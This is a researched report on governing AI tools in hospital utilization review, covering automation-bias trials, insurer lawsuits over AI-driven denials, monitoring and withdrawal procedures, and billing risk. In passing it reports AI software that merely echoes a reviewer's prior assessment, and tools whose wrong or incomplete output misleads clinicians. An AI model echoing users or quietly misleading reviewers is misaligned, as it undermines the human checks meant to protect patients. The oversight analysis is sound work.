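If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the software gives 60%, and the pathologist settles on 50%, the pathologist has moved 10 of the 20 points toward the software's estimate, a weight of 0.5. In a related analysis, Rosbach and colleagues found that the software's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own. This can be reasonable, since averaging two independent estimates of similar quality usually improves on both. But a nurse who opens the software's summary before the chart hasn't formed an estimate of her own to average with it.

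Time pressure makes this worse. The pathologists assessed half of the images under a time limit. They didn't accept wrong advice more often under the limit, but they relied on the software more heavily, and when it misled them, their answers were further from the truth. Experts with more experience, or more confidence in their unaided judgment, relied on it less.

Omitted evidence is a separate problem because even a careful reader can't find it in the summary. In a study by Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, clinicians who had both the source text and the AI summary found only 50.4% of the important omissions. That figure is rough because the study covered 75 reviews by three clinicians, all co-authors. A nurse who sees only the summary would presumably find far fewer.

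Reviewers also tend to agree with the software when disagreeing takes more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort, or if they already had a favorable view of AI. A utilization management screen requires the same kind of extra effort if a nurse can accept the software's answer with one click but has to type a reason for rejecting it.

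Employers can add to this pressure. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026) warns that insurers' reviewers may lack the time, expertise and incentives to review AI recommendations effectively. Hospital reviewers face pressure too, though usually to agree with recommendations that bring in more money.

### Experiments with wrong advice

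The clearest evidence comes from *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. One group's recommendations were unaltered, while the researchers had inserted errors into the other group's recommendations for three of the six cases.

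The physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the leading diagnosis alone, the difference was 18.3 points. These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the physicians consulted the AI, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

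Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied how physicians use AI answers that cite sources. Each of 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI answer to each with the passages it cited. The physicians judged whether the passages supported the AI's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

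In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. When physicians thought none of the citations supported the AI's answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 decisions. When they thought at least one did, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. Some of this very large gap may reflect harder questions, because the researchers didn't assign supportive citations at random. These physicians had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, and some still changed it.

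The harm from wrong AI suggestions varies a lot between studies. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, found that accuracy fell by 4.8 points when the AI was wrong and rose by 13.4 when it was right. Among students, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment with 27 radiologists. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

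*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized crossover trial in which adopting wrong AI advice caused harm in only 0.2% of observations, but that percentage includes observations in which the AI was right. If reviewers adopt a tenth of a tool's errors, the harm rate is 0.2% when the tool is wrong in 2% of cases and 4% when it is wrong in 40%. Language models often misjudge cases with missing information, so a hospital can't assume that the low rate in lung pathology applies to its incomplete charts.

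### How far the results apply to utilization review

These experiments are good evidence that wrong advice misleads trained clinicians. But none of them involved utilization review nurses or decisions about inpatient status, so they don't show how often wrong advice would mislead a nurse checking a patient's status.

The problem could be worse in utilization review. The physicians in Pakistan had the whole written case, but a nurse working from a summary may not see the facts that would expose an error. Status also depends on what a physician expects to happen, so the reviewer often has no test result that settles the question. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify.

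Criteria matching may be safer than diagnosis for the same reason. If the software reports that a patient's potassium was below a threshold, the nurse can check the lab result in a few seconds. She can also call the treating physician, which participants in a test with written cases can't do.

The experiments also used far more errors than a hospital would tolerate. A hospital would soon stop using a tool that was wrong in half of its cases, so the total harm in practice should be smaller. But a nurse who has seen 200 correct summaries in a row may check the next one less carefully than a physician who knows that researchers are watching.

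### The lawsuits against Cigna and UnitedHealth

The central question in two disputes over insurers' decisions is whether the physicians named as reviewers actually reviewed anything. No court has yet decided whether the main allegations in either dispute are true.

A lawsuit alleges that a Cigna system called PxDx let the company's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*). Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, wrote in late September 2026 that Cigna was still fighting the suit. Cigna said publicly in 2023 that the software checks the codes on common, low-cost procedures, and that it doesn't deny anyone care because the check takes place after treatment. Even if that is right, nobody can read a patient's file in one second, so the remaining question is whether these claims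 needed a physician to read the file.

The UnitedHealth case concerns nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital by comparing the patient with earlier ones. The plaintiffs say that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used the estimate in place of physicians' judgment to stop paying for nursing-facility care. The judge dismissed some of their claims but let two contract claims proceed because, under the plan documents, "clinical services staff" and "physicians" were to make the decisions.

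UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) calls nH Predict a "data-driven care support tool". The company says that naviHealth's care coordinators, who are nurses and therapists, may approve care but not deny it, and that a physician reviews the patient's clinical information in every case that might end in a denial based on medical necessity. It also says that the plaintiffs' requests rest on a "faulty premise", because nH Predict doesn't make coverage decisions.

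In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) left that question for later in the case but required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it designed the tool to replace physicians' decisions, how its internal AI board oversaw the tool, and how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made recommendations. UnitedHealth didn't have to disclose the source code. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until December 31, 2026, to request class certification, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

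The often-quoted "90% error rate" for nH Predict is an overturn rate. Potter explains that it comes from the complaint, which says that about 90% of contested denials were reversed but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At that rate, the appeals would be too few and too unrepresentative to show how often the tool was wrong.

Potter reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 goal of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If that is accurate, the algorithm's estimate could have determined the decisions even if a physician signed every denial, as UnitedHealth says, because the coordinators had a strong reason to follow the estimate when choosing which cases to send to the physician. A hospital that ranks its nurses by how often they agree with a score creates the same incentive.

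### Why a high agreement rate proves little

A hospital can't show that its reviews catch the software's errors just by reporting that nurses examine every case and agree with the software 99% of the time. If the software is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and the nurses disagree with it in 10, they miss at least 90 errors.

| Software errors in 1,000 cases | Nurses disagree | Nurses are right to disagree | Errors left after review |
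|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The agreement rate is 99% in all three rows. In the second row, the nurses correct five errors and introduce five new ones, so the hospital would have had just as many errors without their review. In the third row, the review is perfect. The hospital can't tell which row describes its own review unless it knows how often the software is wrong, and it can't learn that from nurses who have already seen the software's answer.

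To estimate how many of the software's errors nurses miss, reviewers can read a random sample of charts without seeing its score or summary, and a second reviewer can settle the cases where they and the software disagree. If the software is wrong in 10 of 100 sampled cases, its true error rate is probably between about 6% and 17%. Even at 6%, it would make 60 errors in 1,000 cases, so nurses who disagreed with it only 10 times would have missed at least 50. If each chart takes an extra 15 minutes without the summary, the sample adds 25 hours of staff time, plus the second reviews, but the hospital doesn't need to repeat it every week.

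### Countermeasures and their costs

Besides using the sample to measure how often the software is wrong, the hospital can use test cases with known errors to measure how often the nurses notice. It takes old charts, plants an error in each summary, such as Saturday's blood pressure presented as Monday's, and mixes these cases into the nurses' ordinary work. If the nurses catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between 67% and 89%. Somebody has to write the cases and make sure that none of them reaches an insurer or a patient's record. The nurses should also know that test cases exist, or they will reasonably see them as a trap.

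Each measurement is a check on the other. If the software is wrong in 10% of cases and nurses catch 80% of its errors, they should disagree with it at least 80 times in 1,000 cases. If the log contains only 10 disagreements, the nurses may have learned to recognize the test cases, or the planted errors may be much easier to spot than real ones.

A popular suggestion is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the software's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this order of work in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 physicians and a customized version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who wrote down their own first scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI scored 87% by itself,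 and the researchers didn't plant errors in its advice, so the trial provides little evidence of how well a first opinion protects against bad advice. In Chanda and colleagues' study, all the physicians had recorded an answer first, and many still abandoned a correct one.

Recording a reviewer's first view is still worthwhile in some cases, because it lets the hospital see when the software changed the reviewer's mind and whether the change was right. In Everett and colleagues' trial, this step added about 57 seconds to a case of ten and a half minutes, or 92 seconds excluding the physicians who didn't follow the instructions. For a nurse with 30 cases a day, it would add roughly 30 to 45 minutes a day.

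The software shouldn't receive the nurse's assessment before it produces its own. When the AI in this trial was given the physician's analysis first, its answer contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when it worked alone. Software that agrees with the nurse after receiving her or his assessment may only be repeating it, even though the agreement looks like confirmation from a second reviewer.

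Links to the source notes are useful and fairly easy to provide. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the AI was right on 92.9% of the questions where physicians judged that a citation supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. But a real passage can be used to support a wrong conclusion, and the links don't show notes the software left out. The nurse should check the date of the passage, read the notes around it, and look for at least one finding that contradicts the software's conclusion. Adding explanations to the AI's predictions doesn't solve the problem either. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an earlier study in which biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 points without explanations and by about 9 points with them.

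Bedi and colleagues tested software that flags important passages missing from a summary. With the flags, clinicians identified 60.3% of omissions, up from 50.4%, and reviews took no longer. Including omissions that only the software identified, the total was 79.0%, so the clinicians seem to have passed over some of what it flagged.

The evidence for warning signals is stronger. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomized 72 physicians with AI training. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The hospital would need to pay for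 three more models to rate each case, and a green light could mislead nurses if all the models share a weakness, as the six models in the Korean drug tests did with missing information.

None of these trials measured the effect of logging override reasons or protecting review time, although there is indirect evidence for both. A log shows where the software repeatedly goes wrong, but requiring an explanation only for disagreement discourages nurses from disagreeing. The hospital can make agreeing and disagreeing take equal effort. A nurse who agrees would select the passage that convinced her, and one who disagrees would select the passage that didn't fit or choose a reason from a short list.

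The pathologists relied more on AI under a time limit, which is a good reason to protect review time. This countermeasure also takes the most staff time, since two extra minutes on each of 1,000 cases add up to about 33 hours. But if a manager cuts the time per case because the software has already processed the chart, nurses have less time to find the software's mistakes.

### Judging complex cases without a summary

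Mello and colleagues propose a stricter rule for insurers. AI could help approve straightforward requests, but a medical professional would judge the complex ones without seeing an AI-curated summary and recommendation to deny. They consider it necessary for a human to review a request thoroughly before denying it, "even if less time is saved".

Following the rule takes considerable time because complex cases have the longest charts. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 monthly cases are complex, and a physician needs 30 minutes to review each one from the chart but 10 from a summary. Applying the rule to all 100 would add about 33 hours of physician time a month.

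Part of that saving disappears if the physician has to be confident that the summary is complete. Bedi and colleagues set their software to flag at least 85% of important omissions, on average. To do this, it had to flag 62% of the sentences in the source notes for summaries of a hospital stay and 66% for discharge summaries drawn from many notes, so a physician who read every flagged sentence would read most of the chart. For short radiology reports, the figure was only 26%.

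The best argument against the rule is that unaided reviewers make mistakes too. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the AI helped physicians correct almost five times as many answers as it led them to change from right to wrong. A hospital that bans the summary would lose such corrections. It could instead have the physician read the chart, write down a view, and only then open the summary to look for anything missed. This takes a little longer than reading the chart alone, and nobody has shown that it produces better status decisions. But it ensures that one person has seen the evidence the software left out.

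A full reading makes most sense before a finding that a stay is unnecessary or a change from inpatient to observation, where a mistake can cause the patient to lose nursing-facility coverage. If those make up 25 of the 100 complex cases, the extra reading takes about 8 hours a month. A physician advisor who has already judged a case and is preparing for a peer-to-peer call can safely start from the software's briefing, provided she checks the facts she plans to cite. The fixed triggers that route cases to reviewers can also select cases for a full reading.

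## How a hospital approves, monitors and withdraws a tool

A hospital needs to know how often a tool is wrong, and in which kinds of case, before it can decide how closely nurses should check the tool's output. It learns this through a procedure that starts before the purchase and lasts as long as the tool is in use. The hospital states the tool's purpose, names an owner, and gets the tool's performance data and known limits from the vendor. It tests the tool on its own cases and then runs a silent trial, in which the tool processes live cases but staff don't see the output. If the results are good enough, the hospital approves the tool with conditions, monitors it, and withdraws it if it fails.

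### What Stanford's researchers found

Mello and colleagues argued for stronger governance in a January 2026 *Health Affairs* paper, *The AI Arms Race in Health Insurance Utilization Review*. They drew on research into how insurers and providers use AI, a review of what vendors offer online, and their own ethical assessments at Stanford Health Care.

The paper describes 21 tools as examples from this market scan, but the researchers didn't test them, so inclusion isn't evidence that a product is accurate. According to Xsolis's *Stanford Analysis Validates Collaborative AI Approach to Utilization Management*, three of the 21 are for concurrent review, three combine predictive and generative AI, and two are "collaborative", meaning that hospitals and insurers share them. Xsolis's tool is in all three groups, and the company presents this as validation of its approach.

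Stanford HEAL-AI's *Our Process* describes an ethical assessment of each tool, in which the team interviews 8 to 10 people, including the tool's developers, the clinicians who want it, its likely users and patients. A standing panel of patients also discusses questions such as how to balance false positives against false negatives. The team aims to finish within 30 days, and the hospital's Data Science Executive Committee then decides whether to go ahead. Asking patients is useful in utilization management because a patient who could lose nursing-facility coverage may worry much more about a wrong observation status than the finance office does.

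Mello and colleagues describe flaws in the tools as well as superficial human review and poorly informed users. Charts often lack information about a patient's support at home, and training data may predate the insurer's current policy. A model that learns from the outputs users accept can get worse if they accept its mistakes. Tools that predict whether an appeal will succeed can also reward insurers for refusing to reverse denials, because a hospital that appeals only when it expects to win will send fewer appeals to an insurer that never gives way.

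Insurers' governance is weak too. Fewer than a quarter tell providers when they use AI, and one large insurer had 1,000 AI tools, which the researchers consider too many for meaningful oversight.

Most of these harms are plausible but have not been measured. *‘Risks of supercharged flaws’ persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say* (Becker's Payer Issues) quotes the paper's statement that no studies have compared denials, or wrongful denials, in reviews with and without AI.

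The researchers make five recommendations:

- Insurers and providers should vet tools before adoption and monitor them afterward.
- Monitoring should go beyond speed and approval rates to cover bias, invented facts and changes in coverage policy.
- Frontline users should learn the tools' common errors.
- Insurers should have a professional judge complex requests without an AI summary.
- Insurers should report publicly which tools they use and with what results.

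The first three apply directly to hospitals. Mello and colleagues want insurers to scrutinize most closely the tools that could wrongly indicate that a request can't be approved. For a hospital, wrongly marking a stay as meeting inpatient criteria is an equally serious error, because the stay may get no further review.

### Purpose, owner and committee

*A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)* (Wells, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the approval procedure at Advocate Health, a large hospital system in the Southeast and Midwest. Every tool has a "business owner", the leader responsible for its deployment, who fills in a form covering the problem to solve, the intended use, the expected benefits, the worst-case scenario and the evidence on accuracy.

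The purpose should be specific enough that the hospital can tell whether the tool has failed. "Show the nurse which InterQual criteria the chart meets at the first review" meets that standard, unlike "improve utilization management." The form is also a good place to ask whether the hospital needs AI at all. NIST's *Manage*, guidance from the federal standards agency, says that AI may not be the right solution to a given problem. Stanford's discharge alert, for example, used a fixed rule rather than AI.

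At Advocate, a clinical leader must own each clinical tool. Utilization management software is partly clinical and partly financial, but the lead physician advisor is a better owner than the head of billing because she can judge whether the software's answers fit the charts. Because she would own the tool, she shouldn't be the only person to judge it.

A committee approves, monitors and withdraws the hospital's AI tools. Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, guidance from the main hospital accreditor and a coalition on health AI, suggests that it include executives, compliance, IT, patient safety, privacy, clinical staff and people affected by the tools. Stanford's executives attend committee meetings instead of sending delegates, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026).

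Advocate's committee reaches its decisions through discussion. This can go badly if the person who wants the tool is also the most senior person present, so a hospital could give certain members a veto on narrow grounds. The following division is a suggestion and is not part of either framework.

| Member | Can stop the tool if |
|---|---|
| Physician who isn't the owner | Blinded review finds too many wrong answers |
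| Lead utilization review nurse | Nurses can't see the source notes or have no time to check them |
| Data scientist | The evidence doesn't support the claimed accuracy |
| Compliance officer | The tool could lead to claims that the chart doesn't support |
| Privacy and security officer | The vendor can't protect patient data or won't limit its reuse |
| Patient representative | No veto, but the committee must answer objections in writing |
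| Finance director | The hospital can't afford it |

The chair can send a tool back for more testing but can't overrule a veto. The finance director can refuse to pay for a tool but can't force its approval on the grounds that it will bring in money.

### What the vendor must disclose

The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to ask how the vendor tested the tool for its intended use, how it checked for bias, and whether it will validate or adjust the tool on a sample that represents the hospital's patients. Mello and colleagues would also require vendors to explain the tool's known limitations and say how they will support monitoring.

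For utilization management, the hospital needs some more specific answers:

- What outcome did the developers train the model to predict?
- Which insurers and years did the training data cover?
- How often does the tool mark an observation patient as an inpatient, and how often does it make the opposite mistake?
- What does it do when the chart lacks a required fact?
- How soon does it reflect a change in InterQual, MCG or an insurer's policy?

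A single accuracy figure is not enough to answer any of these questions. A vendor may decline to reveal how its model works, but it has little excuse for not reporting both false positives and false negatives.

Wells and colleagues found that many products lack the evidence to support their use and need a pilot or more research first. They recommend letting the staff who screen requests reject any that arrive without adequate documents. Otherwise, the hospital's data scientists spend their time searching for information the vendor should have supplied.

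### Testing on local cases

A vendor's results may not hold at another hospital. *Evaluation and Monitoring* gives the example of a model that was tested only at academic medical centers in the Northeast and may do worse at a hospital with a different mix of patients.

Many hospitals nevertheless do no local evaluation, as Mello and colleagues note. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a 2023 national survey. Among hospitals that used predictive models, 61% said they had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% said they had done so for bias. Those figures cover predictive models in general, and hospitals may have since become more careful or may only have bought more software. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) describes surveys of finance leaders,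 but these measure only adoption. In one, 37% of health systems used generative AI in billing and payment work, and 45% applied AI to work on denials.

When a hospital tests the software locally, the judgment of two physician advisors is a better standard for comparison than the status on the hospital's bill, which may be wrong. The advisors read the chart without seeing the software's answer or the bill, and a third settles disagreements.

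*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes several other precautions. Consecutive cases are better than hand-picked ones because they include the ordinary share of borderline patients. The software should receive only the information available when staff would use it. For the woman with chest pain, that means her chart as it stood on Sunday morning, without Monday's test results. The hospital should use the same model version throughout the test and run each case more than once, since a language model can give different answers to the same question.

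Suppose the software is wrong in 18 of 300 cases, or 6%. Its true error rate is then probably between about 4% and 9%, which is precise enough for most decisions. But if only 30 of those cases come from one insurer and the software is wrong in 3 of them, the error rate for that insurer could be from about 3% to 26%. To estimate the rate for smaller insurers or patient groups more precisely, the hospital has to deliberately add more of their cases to the sample.

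### The silent trial

A silent trial, in which the software runs on the live system but no one relies on its output, exposes problems that tests on old charts can't. Notes may arrive hours late, the connection to the laboratory may fail, or a surgical unit may record its plans in a field that the software doesn't read. The trial should include weekends, when charts are often incomplete and fewer people are available to complete them.

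It also avoids a possible weakness of the Baylor study, because staff can't see the score before they decide the patient's status. Agreement between the score and the status is therefore better evidence that the software is right.

The physicians who check a sample of these cases will probably find some wrong statuses. They should read the charts before the hospital sends the bills, so that staff can correct the mistakes. Sometimes they will find an error before the patient leaves, when the hospital may still be able to change the status.

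The silent trial can't show how nurses will behave once they see the output, so a tool that passes should go to a few units first.

### Approval under FAIR-AI and the Joint Commission

FAIR-AI sorts tools by risk. A data scientist and the tool's owner first go through ten screening questions, and a tool that raises no concern is rated low risk. About half of the tools Advocate has reviewed were rated low risk at this stage. The others go through an in-depth review of 16 questions, and the governance committee considers any rated high risk. The committee can approve a tool under high-risk conditions, allow only a pilot or research study, or reject it.

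Most utilization management software would fail the first screen because it supports medical billing. In the in-depth review, a tool is high risk if its billing output goes to an outside party or into the patient's permanent record without human intervention. The rating of an appeal-letter generator therefore depends on whether a person approves each letter. On a literal reading of the questions, a denial score is high risk because it uses claims data, even if nurses check every result. That rating may seem harsh for a tool that only sets the order of work, but the committee can still approve it.

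The Joint Commission guidance is broader and less prescriptive.

| | FAIR-AI | Joint Commission and CHAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Most AI, but not simple rules that users can judge, medical devices, or research with patients' consent | Clinical, administrative and operational AI, including billing and prior authorization |
| Who decides | Data scientist and owner, with the committee for high-risk tools | A governance structure that the hospital designs |
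| Local testing | Needed for a moderate-risk rating unless outside evidence is strong or the settings are very similar | Recommended, by the hospital or with the vendor |
| Monitoring | The owner confirms at regular intervals that the use, data, benefits and risks remain acceptable | More frequent for tools close to care decisions, with extra checks after updates |
| Information for users | A label and repeated training for high-risk tools | Training for each role and access to the tool's documents |

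The test in the local-testing row would normally come before the committee's decision, because a tool that still needs a local test is high risk under FAIR-AI's wording.

Under the Joint Commission guidance, hospitals can check administrative tools less often than clinical ones, but the guidance also recommends asking what could go wrong if a tool performs badly. If utilization management software performs badly, a patient who needs a nursing facility could be billed for her entire stay there. This software therefore deserves more frequent checks than a scheduling tool, though a hospital could easily treat it as administrative and check it once a year.

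Since June 2026, the Joint Commission has also offered a voluntary certification in the responsible use of AI. The standards cover governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and training and transparency, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey network, announced in July that it was the first to qualify. A certificate is reasonable evidence that a hospital has a monitoring process, but the program doesn't certify individual products, so a certificate doesn't show that the hospital's utilization management software is accurate. CHAI has published detailed playbooks to help hospitals qualify. They cover eight areas, including the management of outside vendors, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission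 Launches Certification*.

Both approaches take staff and money. Wells and colleagues suggest that smaller hospitals may need regional partnerships to review high-risk tools. A small hospital that relies on a larger one's review instead should still test the tool on a sample of its own charts, since the larger hospital can't do that for it.

Whichever framework a hospital follows, the approval should be specific. For example, the committee might allow a criteria-matching tool on four medical units, with a nurse confirming every match and no automatic messages to insurers. The approval would cover one model version and expire after 12 months unless the committee renewed it. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) describes similar "sunset" clauses for systems that hospitals can't monitor properly. An expiry date is useful for other tools too,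 because the owner has to justify keeping them.

### The monitoring sheet

Only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment, according to a review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025). Most utilization management software isn't a registered medical device, so the hospital can't expect the FDA to ask for such a plan.

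The hospital should write down in advance which results will trigger an investigation and which will stop the tool. *Policy Cards* (2025) does this for a hypothetical triage agent. A confidence score below 0.8 or any missing vital sign sets off a detector. Critical failures, such as triage without vital signs, trigger a plan to roll back the deployment.

This sheet applies the same idea to a tool that had a 6% error rate in the local test. The limits are examples, and each hospital should set its own.

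| Measure | How the hospital gets it | Investigate | Suspend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in audited charts | Reviewers read 100 random charts a month without the software's output | 10 or 11 errors | 12 or more errors |
| Observation patients marked as inpatients | The same audits, pooled over three months | More than 10% | More than 20% |
| Overrides | Nurses' log, by unit and by direction | Rate doubles or halves | Only if an audit confirms a fault |
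| Results by insurer and patient group | Pooled audits, with extra charts for small groups | Error rate 5 points above the average | Twice the average, confirmed on 50 more charts |
| Missing facts | 20 test charts a month, each without a required fact | The software clears 1 or 2 | The software clears 3 or more |
| Criteria or model update | The software reruns 200 stored charts | More than 10 answers change | More than 10 correct answers become wrong |
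| Critical events | Staff reports and system logs | Any near miss | A letter or status change goes out without human approval |

The limits for the monthly audit are a compromise between false alarms and delay. If the true error rate is still 6%, an audit will find 12 or more errors by chance in about one month in 60. If the rate has doubled to 12%, a single audit will find that many slightly more than half the time, and at least one of three monthly audits will do so about nine times in ten. Suspending the tool at 10 errors would catch the change sooner, but it would also stop a sound tool about once every 13 months, so 10 errors lead to an investigation instead.

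*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) warns that an average can hide a failure in one group. Suppose the software has a 5% error rate for 900 patients and a 20% error rate for another 100 whose insurer has just changed its policy. The overall error rate is only 6.5%. For the same reason, the hospital should compare patient groups by characteristics such as age, race, sex, disability and language.

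Overrides are harder to interpret. A rise could mean the software has become worse, a new nurse is unusually careful, or patients have become sicker. A drop could mean the software has improved or nurses have stopped checking it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) recommends looking for clusters of overrides and changes in how long staff take to process the output, and having senior clinicians separate random variation from a real trend. If a cluster appears on one unit right after an update, the hospital should call the vendor that day.

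Dolin and colleagues would test separately for changes in the data and for a decline in performance. The first test is faster because the hospital can run it without knowing the right answers. If the software marks 70% of patients as inpatients one month and 80% the next, the hospital can see the change immediately. But a bad flu season could cause the same shift, so a shift alone isn't enough reason to suspend the tool.

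Updates need their own check because they can change a tool's answers overnight. The hospital can run the tool on 200 stored charts before and after an update, and staff only have to read the charts where the answer changed. If the update changes the criteria themselves, some answers previously marked correct may now be wrong, and a nurse has to correct those first. An InterQual update doesn't alter the two-midnight rule, so a Medicare patient's correct status should stay the same even if the checklist result changes.

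### Suspension and withdrawal

The owner or the compliance officer should be able to suspend the tool the same day, without waiting for the committee to meet. Nurses then return to the manual routine, which the hospital needs to keep in writing and practice occasionally. Since manual work is slower, the plan should specify which cases nurses review first.

After a hospital turns off a tool because of an error, it still has to find the cases the tool influenced since the last satisfactory audit, review those with the same kind of error, and correct any affected bills. It can do this only if the system recorded which version it used and what it displayed for each patient.

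The committee then decides whether the vendor can fix the problem. The tool should pass the test it failed, using new cases, before staff see its output. If the cause is workload or a confusing screen, retraining the model won't help.

A hospital may also withdraw a tool that works as intended but isn't worth its cost. Christopher Sharp, Stanford's chief medical information officer, describes the need to find unsuccessful uses quickly and end them, according to Healthcare Innovation. The 2021 framework also recommends a plan for removing a tool safely if the vendor goes out of business or stops supporting it. The contract should let the hospital keep the tool's logs, because an auditor may ask about a claim years after the tool is removed.

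### Tools chosen to raise revenue

A utilization management tool that wrongly favors inpatient status can look successful because its errors bring in more money. A hospital that judges the tool by revenue alone can't tell whether the added revenue came from correcting mistakes or from unjustified claims.

AI scribes, which write visit notes from recorded conversations, raise a similar question. HIT Consultant (2026) describes a health system where use of the highest visit level rose by 5% after it introduced scribes, and this increase brought in over $1,000 more per provider per month. Physicians may previously have left work they did out of their notes, or the new notes may exaggerate what they did. Axios also distinguishes earning more from earning more than the care justifies. This evidence shows how documentation software can raise revenue without any change in care, though it isn't about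 inpatient status.

The False Claims Act makes a hospital liable if it knowingly submits a false claim to the government. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and the government doesn't have to prove a specific intent to defraud. The hospital can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Employees can bring these cases on the government's behalf and receive part of any money recovered. In a 2014 dispute that didn't depend on AI, Community Health Systems agreed to pay about $98 million to settle allegations that it had, among other things, billed for inpatient care that should have been outpatient or observation care.

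An unintended software error isn't by itself a violation, but the hospital's legal risk grows if it learns of a pattern of errors and doesn't correct it. Suppose an audit in March shows that the tool marks many observation patients as inpatients, but the hospital keeps the same settings until September because revenue is up. Claims submitted after the audit would be much harder to defend than earlier ones. Avoiding the audit wouldn't protect the hospital, because deliberate ignorance also counts as knowledge. The hospital must also return Medicare overpayments once it has identified them.

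One protection is to train the model on physicians' judgments rather than on which inpatient claims were paid. Traditional Medicare pays most claims without a medical review, so payment is poor evidence that the status was right, and a model trained to predict it will learn to treat unsupported claims as successes when nobody reviews them. The physicians would read only what was in the chart at the time of the order and decide whether it supported an expectation of two midnights. Their labels cost more than payment records, and they will sometimes disagree, but the labels measure what the hospital has to certify.

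A hospital that buys a finished product usually can't change what the model was trained to predict, but it can still use the physicians' judgments in its local test and choose a cutoff that limits wrong inpatient answers. The compliance officer should approve any later change to the cutoff, since lowering it can add inpatient claims, just as retraining the model can.

The other protection is the audit sample. Suppose reviewers read 100 random traditional Medicare charts and decide that 80 patients belonged in inpatient care and 20 in observation. The software marks 2of the 80 as observation and 6 of the 20 as inpatient. It is 92% accurate, and its eight errors are too few to reach even the lower limit for the monthly audit, but it misclassifies 30% of the observation patients. Average payments differ by $3,400, so if staff followed the software every time, the hospital would lose about $6,800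 on the two misclassified inpatients and collect about $20,400 too much on the six misclassified observation patients.

A sample of denied claims would miss those six patients if Medicare paid, and a sample of overrides would miss them if the nurse agreed with the software. A search for observation patients who might qualify as inpatients would also miss them. The compliance office should therefore draw the sample at random from all cases, including paid inpatient stays, and add extra stays of fewer than two midnights. The reviewers shouldn't know the software's answer or what the hospital was paid.

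The vendor's fee can create the same conflict. A vendor that receives a share of the additional inpatient revenue earns more when its software marks more patients as inpatients, whether or not the charts support it. A flat fee gives the vendor less reason to favor either status. *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (Jain, Cheatham and colleagues, 2024) calls for business models in which AI improves care while controlling costs.

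## How to introduce the tool to nurses and physicians

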